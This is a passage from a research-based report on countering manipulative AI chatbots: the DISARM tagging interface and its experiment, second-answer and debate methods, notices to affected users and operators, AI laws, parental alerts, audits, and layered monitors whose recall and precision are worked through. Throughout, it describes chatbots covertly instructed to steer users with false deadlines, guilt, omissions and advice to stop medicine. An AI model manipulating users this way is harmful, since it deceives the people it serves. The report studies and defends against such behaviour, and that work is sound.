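In DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues built, the user chats as normal until the chatbot's third reply, when a notice she can't skip appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and labels the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. Tags appear under the earlier replies at the same time, so she can see that the manipulation began while the conversation still felt ordinary. After a short tutorial, everything else is optional.

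From then on, each reply that uses a tactic has a small tag beneath it showing the kind of pressure. If she clicks on the reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase and names which of 17 tactics it uses. It also explains in a sentence how the tactic may be working on her and describes the hidden incentive it may serve. Other replies with the same kind of pressure stay bright while the rest of the conversation dims, so a repeated tactic is easy to see.

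A session summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows the share of replies that used a tactic, an overall "influence level", the tactics used and the number of replies that served each hidden incentive. It ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done. The summary is normally a small button in a corner of the screen. The button grows and wiggles when there is something new to read.

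The first design had a panel always open beside the chat, listing every tactic so far with excerpts. Smith and colleagues dropped it after interviewing 12 people who had tried it. The participants rarely used the panel, found the amount of information overwhelming and often simply carried on with the conversation. They preferred the tags, which took no effort to read. One participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the tags made this more apparent. The notice also sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply it was about, so the researchers delayed it.

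All 12 participants came from the researchers' own networks, were aged 22 to 35, and had a degree or were studying for one. A screen that overwhelmed them would probably be worse for most of a company's users. But dropping the panel also removed its examples of how an assistant without the hidden incentive might have replied. These were the closest thing in DISARM to the context Tarsney wanted, and only the short note in the summary replaced them.

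### What the layer changed

In the main experiment, 488 people in the US asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen from a short list, such as overwork or whether to trust companies with personal data. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief about that topic without revealing this aim. It could use at most one tactic per reply, and it backed off when someone resisted. Each participant sent seven to ten messages and rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after. DISARM was on for 238 of the participants.

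Without the layer, participants moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the layer may have removed anywhere from half of the shift to all of it. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 22 points in both groups, so some people with the layer must still have moved a long way.

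Participants became about 11 points more confident in their answers whether or not they had the layer. A company therefore couldn't tell from users' confidence whether the layer was protecting them. Their opinions of the chatbot, by contrast, differed sharply between the groups:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without the layer | With the layer | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
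| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The layer reduced people's intention to follow the advice by less than it reduced their trust in the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues take this as a reason not to judge protection by awareness alone. But the smaller drop may not be a failure, because the question was about following "at least some" of the advice, and a person can distrust an adviser and still follow the parts that make sense.

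The researchers then told everyone that the chatbot had been manipulating them, and why. People who hadn't had the layer became less willing to act on the advice, but their average rating fell only to 3.63, still above the 3.23 that the group with the layer had given before the explanation. In this study, seeing the tactics during the conversation put people off the advice more than a full explanation afterwards did. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the harmful belief again after the explanation, so its effect on beliefs is unknown.

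The layer also lowered people's trust in AI assistants generally. Among those who had it, agreement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while it hardly changed in the other group (4.60 to 4.54). This lower trust could protect people if their next assistant is also manipulative, or make them dismiss good advice from an honest one.

It isn't clear which part of DISARM reduced the belief shift, because Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together against a chat with no warning. The policy card described earlier disclosed a chatbot's aim once and halved its influence, so DISARM's statements of the hidden incentive might account for much of the effect. The two studies' chatbots and topics differed too much to show whether tags add anything to such a card. Participants may also have been reluctant to report agreeing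 with a chatbot after seeing it repeatedly labeled manipulative.

### How people answered a chatbot they knew was manipulative

Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from people with the layer into five groups, and a message could belong to more than one. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who sent more messages in that group tended to move further toward the harmful belief.

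| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" | +0.28 |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot | 24.0% | "what are the other ways?" | −0.13 |
| Showing doubt or emotion | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" | −0.22 |
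| Challenging its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" | −0.08 (not significant) |

People disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they asked why it was making them. They told it to stop manipulating in only eight messages. The 40.5% figure overstates how passive people were, because it seems to include messages they wrote before the notice appeared, which may be as many as a third of the total. The researchers didn't classify the other group's messages, so there is no way to tell whether the layer made people argue more.

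The correlations are weak, and they don't show that arguing protects anyone. Someone who already disagreed with the chatbot would probably have argued more and been swayed less anyway. Users can also resist silently, by reading a tag, typing "thanks" and ignoring the advice, which may be why the average shift was so small even though so few people confronted the chatbot.

Still, many users may not know what to do after seeing a tag. Smith and colleagues suggest that the interface could help users ask for evidence or the other side of the argument. They also want the system to react when a user objects, for example by dropping the hidden aim or passing the conversation to another model. In the invented chatbot, a button marked "Show me the free plan" under a tagged reply would be more useful than another explanation of cognitive pressure.

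### Tags without the model's own plan

The biggest obstacle to using DISARM in a real product is that its tags came from the manipulating chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a company wouldn't have. Smith and colleagues call this an "oracle" design. It let them test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector, but it also means the 78% reduction was achieved with nearly perfect information about the chatbot's tactics. The classifier they tried instead barely agreed with their own labels.

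A company can still supply parts of the layer without a classifier. If the system prompt states the aim, the interface can quote it. Tarsney proposes requiring all AI-generated text to carry its prompt and the name of the model version, which would give outside tools the same information. The company can also check some tactics against its records, for example by comparing a claimed deadline with the price list. Someone still has to judge flattery, guilt and similar tactics from the wording and context.

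A company that can detect a tactic well enough to tag it could also block the reply, and Smith and colleagues suggest using the chatbot's plan to do this. For a false deadline, blocking or correcting the reply is clearly better than tagging it. Tags make more sense when the company is unsure, because a user who sees a wrong tag still gets the full reply, which a wrong block would withhold. They also suit outsiders, such as the maker of a browser plugin, who can't change what the chatbot writes.

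### When the tags are wrong

Users will sometimes disagree with a tag, and they may have good reason to. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people compared AI replies and picked the most manipulative one. Pairs of raters agreed at a rate of 0.59, about the same as the 0.60 expected by chance. Their combined answers contained a real signal, but any single judgement was unreliable. In the DISARM interviews, nobody rejected a tag outright. However, those tags came from the chatbot's own plan, and someone who sees "emotional pressure" under a friendly sentence may find pressure in it because the tag suggested it.

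A false tag can cause serious harm. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a user who is being sued over a debt that she could lose the case by default if she doesn't reply by Friday. A classifier that looks for urgency might tag this as cognitive pressure, and she might then ignore the deadline. DISARM's experiment can't show how often people would react like this, because everyone in it talked to a manipulative chatbot. A company should also test its tagging layer on an honest version of its chatbot and measure how much good advice people reject.

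Careful wording can limit the harm from a mistaken tag. "Manipulation: false urgency" is an accusation that may be wrong, whereas the user can check a tag like "This reply gives a deadline. We could not find it in our price list." If that tag appeared under advice about a court case, the mention of a price list would look out of place, and the user would be more likely to see that the tag was a mistake.

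Missed tactics are a different problem, because users may trust an untagged reply more than they would if there were no tags at all. How much this matters depends on how often the layer misses manipulation. A rough calculation can assume that beliefs shift by 3.3 points in manipulative conversations that the layer catches, and by 15.3 points when there is no layer. If the layer catches 80% of manipulative conversations, the missed ones would have to shift beliefs by about 63 points, four times the usual amount, before users were worse off on average than without it. If it catches only 30%, a shift of about 20 points, a third more than usual, would be enough. With a weak classifier, tagging some tactics may therefore not be better than tagging none. The experiment gives no estimate of this extra trust, because DISARM was meant to tag every tactic the chatbot used.

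The number of tags is also a poor measure of how far the chatbot is influencing someone. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the study from which DISARM took its list of tactics, applied existing detection methods to 1,035 conversations and compared the results with how far people's beliefs shifted. For three yes-or-no detectors, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. Either the detectors were poor, or the presence of a tactic matters less than other things in the conversation. Language models that predicted the belief shift directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their typical error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale. That is too inaccurate for showing an individual user an "influence level". A low reading could reassure someone whose mind the chatbot had changed completely, so the company should leave this feature out.

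### Reassuring people into staying

Even a layer with accurate tags could do harm if it makes people feel safe with a chatbot they ought to leave. Smith and colleagues call this a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns users about manipulation while implying that it is safe to continue. Their experiment couldn't test this, since participants had to send at least seven messages to finish. It also covered only one session, and users may stop noticing the tags after a few weeks, when they have come to rely on the chatbot and still believe the layer is protecting them.

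The company has a financial reason to ignore this risk. If a transparency layer keeps worried customers from leaving, the company makes money from it even though the model still manipulates them.

Smith and colleagues recommend responses that become stronger as the manipulation continues. The interface could first help the user question a reply, then suggest a new conversation, a different assistant or a source that isn't an AI, and finally help her stop using the system. The invented company could move a conversation to another model after the second tagged reply and show a link to the page for closing an account. It should also publish in the session summary a date by which it will fix or withdraw the chatbot. Later studies should let participants leave whenever they like and record when they do.

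### A second answer beside the first

Tags can't mark what the chatbot leaves out, such as a free plan. A second model that answers the same question without the sales instructions could supply the missing fact.

Chandler tested a version of this idea in *TruthBot*. While one model answers the user's question, a second receives the same question with instructions to give the strongest evidence on all sides and make clear where experts agree. The user sees both answers. The method needs no access to the first model's prompt or plan, so it could run in a browser extension, but it roughly doubles the computing required.

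The users in Chandler's test were language models. The test ran 18,000 conversations about 15 claims on topics such as vaccine safety. Each simulated user started with a belief of 50 out of 100 and had three exchanges with a model told either to help or to argue for the less well-supported side. On its own, the arguing model moved users 19 to 27 points away from the evidence, depending on the models used. A second answer reduced this shift by 30% to 71% in five of the six combinations of models, and in the sixth, users ended up 7 points closer to the evidence than they started. When the first model was honest, the second answer did little harm and usually helped slightly.

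Results varied widely between topics. In one combination, the second answer turned a 29-point shift against fluoridated water into a 20-point shift in its favour. For the claim that 5G phone masts damage health, it made little difference (34 points without it, 33 with it). Chandler suggests that the second answer works best where science has a clear answer, but this doesn't explain the 5G result. On whether economic sanctions work, even the model told to be helpful moved users 24 points away from what Chandler counted as the truth. That result may be due as much to Chandler's choice of correct answer as to the model, and a company would also have to settle who decides what a balanced answer is.

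Chandler also had a third model compare the two answers and guess whether the first was manipulative. In a test where half the conversations were manipulative, the best combination was right 96% of the time but wrongly flagged about 8% of the honest ones. For the invented chatbot, where only 0.5% of conversations are manipulative, about 6% of that combination's flags would be correct. The second answer is therefore more promising as something for users to read than as a detector.

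Simulated users read both answers and start with no preference between them, but real users may skip the second or trust whichever agrees with them. The closest evidence from people comes from studies in which two AI advisers argue opposite sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people with firm views on COVID-19 judge whether factual claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard two opposing advisers. After they heard a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, their accuracy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before. When a single adviser argued against people who had started with the right answer, only about half kept it.

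That is encouraging, but the advantage over a single adviser was clear only for people with mainstream views about COVID-19, not for sceptics. An older study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found that judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI adviser, which was not a significant difference. Its AI debaters were poor at quoting useful evidence, and newer models may do better. An opposing voice also does not cancel out a manipulative style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

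The invented company would be safest starting with questions whose answers it can check. When a user asks which plan she needs, a second model with the current price list and no instruction to sell could answer alongside the first, and reviewers could compare its answers with the list. Reviewers would have no such list for advice about a family quarrel, so a second answer might only give the user another confident opinion.

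## Telling affected users, operators and authorities

Filters, warnings and tags can only help with future conversations. By the time a company has fixed its chatbot, some people will already have bought a plan, kept an account open or stopped taking a medicine because of what it wrote, and most of them won't know that anything was wrong. The company can tell them, and it may also need to tell the operators who use its model, children's parents or a regulator, though the law requires less of this than one might expect.

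### Working out who was exposed

Suppose the invented chatbot manipulated users in 5,000 conversations a day for 30 days, or 150,000 in total. The two-stage monitor described earlier would have flagged 108,000 of these, along with about 15,000 harmless conversations. If the company wrote only to the people in flagged conversations, it would miss the other 42,000 manipulative conversations, more than a quarter of the total.

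Business records are a better way to identify users affected by the fake deadlines. The company can search its stored replies for every mention of an offer ending, check each one against that day's price list, and match the false ones to purchases. If one in twenty of the manipulative conversations ended in the purchase of a $20 plan, there would be 7,500 purchases worth $150,000. Some of these buyers would have bought the plan anyway, but neither they nor the company can reliably tell which, so it is simplest to treat every purchase that followed a false deadline as affected.

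A company can't directly trace which users were swayed by guilt, but it can look for people who asked to cancel, received a guilt-inducing reply and stayed, and write to them. Other affected users have to rely on a public statement.

Email is too slow for people whom the chatbot encouraged to stop taking medicine. At ten people a day, there would be about 300 of them after a month. The company should interrupt their next session with a message written by a clinician, and phone them if it has their number. Some people will get the message by mistake, but advice to speak to a pharmacist before stopping a medicine does little harm.

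A careless notice can itself do harm. For example, a user's husband might be the first to read an email headed "Our chatbot's advice about your divorce". The email should say only that the user has an important message in their account, and the subject should appear only after they log in.

### What a correction can still undo

The most direct evidence on late correction comes from a study by Salvi and colleagues. Before a debriefing, roughly 35% of participants kept their book instead of taking $1. Afterwards the share was about 5 percentage points lower, so about six in seven of those who had kept the book still did. The drop was 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had listed sponsored books first without talking them up, and 1.2 points, which could be chance, among people who had used an ordinary search page.

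The 5-point drop understates the effect on people who had been steered, because the groups also included people who hadn't. Without labels, the persuasive chatbot had changed the choice of about 41% of people. If these people kept their books as often as everyone else, about 14% of the group had been steered to a book and kept it. Even if the whole drop came from this 14%, the correction changed the minds of only about a third of them.

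Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot led people to choices they were willing to stand by. That may be right, but participants couldn't pick another book, and they were offered only $1 to give up one that cost $7.40 on average. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the money. The extra dollar apparently changed far more decisions than learning about the manipulation did, so a company should probably worry more about the refund than about the wording of the explanation.

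In the experiment with the DISARM interface, too, people who learned of the manipulation only afterwards remained fairly willing to follow the chatbot's advice. Participants in both studies received the explanation within minutes. Nobody seems to have tested a notice that arrives weeks later, when the user may remember the conclusion but not the conversation.

No AI company appears to have published the results of telling individual users that its model had manipulated them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI explained itself to the general public. When Allan Brooks wrote to its support team about his delusional spiral, he at first got advice on changing settings. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a similar lack of response to reports of harmful content.

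### A notice for the invented chatbot

The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a complete notice to one buyer. All of its details are invented.

| The notice | Why the sentence is there |
|---|---|
| On 9 March our chatbot told you that the half-price offer on the paid plan ended at midnight. | She can recognise the conversation. "Our chatbot may have influenced you" would leave her guessing. |
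| That was false, and the price was the same the next day. | It corrects the claim with a fact she can check. |
| We had instructed the chatbot to increase upgrades, and we deleted that instruction on 31 March. | It says whose aim the chatbot was serving, and whether it still is. |
| You bought the plan an hour later, so we have refunded your $20. | The refund is automatic because many people would leave a purchase as it stands, even after learning how they came to make it. |
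| You can keep using the plan free of charge until 9 May. | She has time to decide. A sudden loss of access would put her under a real deadline. |
| The free plan also sends bill reminders, and this page compares the two. | The chatbot had left this out. |
| If you would rather leave, this link closes your account in one step. | She doesn't have to discuss it with the chatbot. |
| The chatbot may have given you one-sided advice in other conversations, which you can reread here. | The monitor misses cases, so the company can't promise that this was the only one. |
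| If you made a decision about a debt or a job after one of them, please check it with someone independent of us. | A refund can't repair these decisions, and the company is a poor judge of its own advice. |
| A member of staff will answer if you reply to this message. | A chatbot shouldn't handle complaints about itself. |

The company shouldn't add a discount for customers who stay, because the notice would then be another attempt to keep them. Its lawyers may object to the notice's third sentence, which admits that the company gave the instruction and could be used in a lawsuit. But without that sentence, the user would think the chatbot had made a random mistake and would have less reason to recheck its other advice.

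If only the monitor flagged a user, and the records show no purchase or false deadline, the notice has to open with less certainty: "We think our chatbot may have put unfair pressure on you when you asked to close your account on 9 March." The user should be able to open the conversation and see for themselves.

### Notice to operators

A developer that rents out its model often can't contact the model's users directly. If a budgeting app runs on the model, the app's owner has the customers' names and addresses, so the developer has to tell the owner about the manipulation, and the owner has to tell the customers.

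The notice should give the model version, the dates, the tactic, and the kind of instruction that triggers it, along with test conversations that operators can replay through their own products. In the earlier invented example, the new model used guilt often only when it ran with one operator's sales prompt, which neither the developer nor the operator could have found out alone. An operator that spots the problem first should tell the developer, since other operators with similar prompts probably have it too.

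An operator whose revenue rose because of the guilt lines has little reason to forward the developer's notice to its customers. The contract should therefore set a deadline for forwarding the notice and allow the developer to suspend access if the operator ignores it. If the operator wrote the manipulative instruction, the developer should also require the operator to remove it.

### What the law requires

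The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning what the chatbot did. Article 5 prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Significant harm probably doesn't include a $20 purchase prompted by a fake deadline, but it might include a loan that someone takes out in fear.

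Older consumer law covers the deadline better. The EU's list of commercial practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, whether a person or a program makes the claim.

The table lists the main AI-specific rules. The EU fines are the fixed sum or the share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Timing | Penalty |
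|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Banned since February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7% |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A person starts talking to an AI, unless that is obvious | By the first interaction; applies since 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, such as a death, involving a high-risk system | A report within 15 days, or 10 after a death, once the high-risk rules apply | Set by national law |
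| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose AI code | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; under the code, within 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| California, SB 243 | A user of a companion chatbot expresses suicidal thoughts | A referral to crisis services during the conversation | Private lawsuits, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
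| California, Adam's Law | A new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use | A risk assessment before release, from 1 July 2027 | Lawsuits by public prosecutors and by harmed children |
| New York, companion-chatbot law | A conversation with an AI companion; signs of suicidal thoughts | A reminder that it is an AI at the start and every three hours; a crisis referral | Up to $15,000 a day |

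The general-purpose AI code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, but defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. That definition fits an influence campaign before an election much better than a chatbot pressing customers to keep a subscription.

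California's two laws overlap. The governor approved the first in October 2025 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The second, Adam's Law, was signed in September 2026 and is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), it replaces the earlier law's special duties toward users known to be minors with much broader ones. An operator must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were a child (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* (2026) dates that duty from 1 January 2027, but the law's official digest gives a date six months later, in July.

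Adam's Law deals with manipulation more directly than most laws. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence in children or flattering them more than the context warrants. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes default settings under which the chatbot remembers nothing between conversations, although special provisions apply from age 16, and children can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, and excludes customer-service bots. It would probably cover the invented chatbot, which discusses family quarrels and remembers its users.

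China's interim measures for human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, set emotional boundaries and call for services to prevent overdependence and avoid replacing human company, Help Net Security reports. According to the same article, most of the new rules in this area rely on telling users that they are talking to a machine, which has shown little effect on how much a chatbot persuades people.

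None of the EU, California or New York rules in the table would require the invented company to report its 5,000 manipulative conversations a day. Article 5 forbids the worst of them but doesn't require a company to report itself. The incident rules depend on serious harm, such as a death, so a company might have to report that a user died after stopping a medicine, but it would not have to report a month of fake deadlines. These reports go to an authority, and the rules give a manipulated adult no right to be told.

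### Alerts to parents

Adam's Law will require operators to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Operators must also tell parents when a child turns off safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). OpenAI, which supported the law, already alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's. These alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violent activity and, since August 2026, eating disorders.

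The listed alerts all concern what the child says or does. OpenAI's rules prohibit ChatGPT from encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers, but none of these alerts would notify a parent if it did.

Existing alerts to parents are unreliable. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts in the names of four invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. They wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between under five minutes and an hour, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. Wider testing on two other accounts included 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource, and the linked parents received four alerts. Two came before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after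 the launch came within the hour.

OpenAI disputes what this shows. It told Marketplace, for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that much of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI had told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but added this to its help pages only afterwards. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They stood by their conclusion but didn't say how many accounts were in each group, so it is hard to know how much the delay affected the result. A parent who linked an account during a crisis would presumably not have known about the delay either.

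The institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history rather than on how serious a message is, but a later test gives some reason to doubt that. Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, used four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each in Ireland, the UK, the US and Canada. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the accounts had been linked for at least a day. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents never received one.

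The group's own announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), is harsher, saying that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Both descriptions can be true, since Brinsa counts only three alerts in the whole test, which began with 120 questions and included a round of follow-ups. If Brinsa's details are right, new accounts can trigger an alert quickly, so the three-hour rule doesn't explain the lack of alerts in North America. Four accounts are too few to determine the cause.

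Families seem to want alerts. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports that 89% of parents and 81% of teenagers surveyed said it would be helpful to warn parents about a concerning question. But alerts can endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. For example, one fictional teenager created by the Youth AI Safety Institute tells ChatGPT that her abusive father, who lives with her, would kill her if it contacted him. A more sensitive alert system would reach him sooner. Letting teenagers name another adult in advance to receive alerts would reduce this risk, though an abused teenager may have nobody to name.

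The invented company could send a different kind of alert when its own chatbot is at fault. If a reviewer confirms that the chatbot made a child feel guilty for leaving, the company could tell the child and the parent what the chatbot did. It could leave out what the child said, to protect some of the child's privacy.

### The company as judge of its own product

The company makes every decision described so far, from how to define manipulation to who gets a notice, and it may profit from the behaviour. In the invented case, fake deadlines brought in $5,000 a day, while an honest notice would cost $150,000 in refunds and drive away some customers. This can affect the outcome even if nobody lies. Staff can adopt a slightly narrower definition of guilt-tripping, or rank the problem as "moderate", and each choice will look reasonable by itself.

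Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to earn users' trust, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

The rules on testing AI models leave much of this conflict in place. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that companies mostly assess themselves under both the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models. They choose the method, define the harmful behaviour and publish the result without outside confirmation. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and saw social media companies give researchers access to data and then withdraw it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers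 who were studying its political advertising, and in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics.

Chatbots are harder to study from outside than social media, because only the user and the company see a conversation. Outside testers have to invent users, as the two groups testing parental alerts did. They can show that a safeguard fails this way, but not how often it fails real people. They also can't see facts that only the company holds, such as the three-hour delay.

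Outside groups that test a company's model also have interests of their own. Common Sense Media, the parent organisation of the Youth AI Safety Institute, sponsored Adam's Law, and the institute then reported that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the measure's requirements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it also takes money from makers of products it evaluates but keeps full editorial control. It published examples of its prompts, its account settings and OpenAI's objection about linking, so readers have some basis for judging the result themselves.

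To check the invented company's claims, an auditor would need to see:

- a random sample of conversations that the auditor draws, including ones the monitor didn't flag, with the model version and full system prompt for each;
- the drafts that the output filter changed or blocked, since the final replies alone would hide a model that was getting worse;
- the codebook and every past version of it, to catch a fall in manipulation that came from a new definition;
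- what the company rewards in training and in A/B tests, especially whether a user who stays counts as a success;
- the log of flags, showing who opened each one, when, and what they did;
- the rule for deciding who received a notice, and the people it left out.

The auditor should label part of the sample without knowing what the monitor decided, to get an independent estimate of the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. Because real conversations are private, the auditor would have to work on the company's systems with names removed, or use donated transcripts. Donated transcripts are easier to share, but they come from people who chose to take part, so they can't show how common manipulation is.

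Adam's Law is the first in the US to require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, trade associations led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill as too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group argued that it would be hardest on startups. The cost is a fair concern, because a small company might spend more on the audit than on fixing its chatbot.

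The law also limits who can see these audits. The state's Attorney General can obtain a report for cause but must keep it confidential. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot would still rely largely on what the company chooses to publish and on tests with fictional child users.

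## Combining the measures and checking that they worked

A company can't start all of these measures at once, and some don't work until others are in place. It can post a general warning within hours, but it can't add tags that name a tactic until it has a monitor to detect that tactic. The order also matters because the company can't show that a fix worked unless it knows how the chatbot behaved before the fix.

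### The first day, the first week and the following months

The table gives a possible order for the invented chatbot. A developer whose model runs in many operators' products would need longer.

| When | What the company does | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Saves the faulty configuration and the logs | Nothing |
| First day | Moves conversations about medicines to another model | A working router and a replacement tested on such conversations |
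| First day | Deletes "Increase upgrades", or rolls back the model | The saved configuration |
| First day | Posts a warning with links to the price page and Settings | One verified transcript or instruction |
| First week | Replays conversations and reads a random sample | The saved configuration and a written definition of manipulation |
| First week | Starts a monitor that uses a general language model | A codebook |
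| First week | Corrects false deadlines in replies, and refunds buyers | Price records, stored replies and purchase records |
| Following months | Retrains the model | Labelled examples, and a second judge that plays no part in the training |
| Following months | Tags tactics in replies | A monitor accurate enough to be worth showing to users |
| Following months | Follows up users and admits an auditor | The measurements from the first week |

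Some measures require changes to others. Once the company deletes the sales instruction, a warning that begins "We have instructed this chatbot to sell you the paid plan" is no longer true, so the company has to put it in the past tense or remove it. A rollback changes the kinds of manipulation the monitor has to find, so staff need to check the monitor's recall again.

OpenAI followed a similar order in 2025 when it tried to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. On 2 September it previewed its plans for the next 120 days, with rerouting due within a month. It released the retrained model on 3 October and published measurements on 27 October.

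Slow measures are easy to abandon once the emergency seems over. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that safety researchers at OpenAI wanted to prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the supporting study was too small. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Each measure in the last three rows of the table should therefore have a named owner and a date.

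### What the layers add up to

Suppose that curtailing cuts the chatbot's manipulative conversations from 5,000 a day to 1,000. A filter with the two-stage monitor's recall of 72% would then stop 720 of those and leave 280. If a warning halves the chatbot's influence in the remaining conversations, as the intent disclosure did in the policy experiment, their total influence would equal that of 140 conversations without a warning, a reduction of 97% from the original 5,000.

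This calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, so that a conversation that gets past one measure is no more likely than any other to get past the next. There is good reason to doubt this, because curtailing removes the obvious manipulation first, and filters also catch obvious manipulation best. Suppose the manipulation was obvious in 4,000 of the original conversations and subtle in 1,000, and the filter catches 82.5% of the obvious cases and 30% of the subtle ones. Its overall recall is then 72%. If curtailing removes all the obvious cases, the same filter has a recall of only 30%.

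The filter now leaves manipulation in 700 conversations. If the company's warnings name particular tactics and depend on the same monitor, they won't appear in any of those 700, so they won't reduce the manipulation's effect on those users.

| Invented figures, per day | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations at the start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| After curtailing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
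| After the filter | 280 | 700 |
| Full-strength equivalent after the warning | 140 | 700 |
| Total reduction | 97% | 86% |

Five times as much manipulation remains in the second case as in the first, although the two percentages look similar. Curtailing accounts for 80 of the 86 percentage points, the filter for the other 6, and the warning for none. A general warning, shown in every conversation, would still reach the 700 conversations. If it halved the chatbot's influence there too, the remaining manipulation would be equivalent to 350 conversations, a reduction of 93%. The company gains more from a second measure that fails in different cases than from one that relies on the same monitor.

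The "equivalent" figures can also mislead. If a warning halves the average influence of 280 conversations, the chatbot still tries to manipulate 280 people. The warning may not halve the influence of appeals to guilt or of advice that leaves something out, which are the kinds of manipulation most likely to remain.

Reducing manipulation also makes the monitor's flags less reliable. With 5,000 manipulative conversations a day, 88% of the flags that survived both checks were right. With 1,000, the monitor correctly flags 720 conversations and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 59%. If the remaining cases are subtler and it catches only 300 of them, its precision falls to 38%, and most of the tags that users see are wrong. Staff might think the monitor has broken, but it is wrongly flagging the same number of conversations as before, and there is less manipulation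 to find.

Counting flags would also exaggerate the company's success. In the correlated case, correct flags fall from 3,600 a day to 300, or by 92%, while the model's attempts fall by only 80%.

### Which outcome improved

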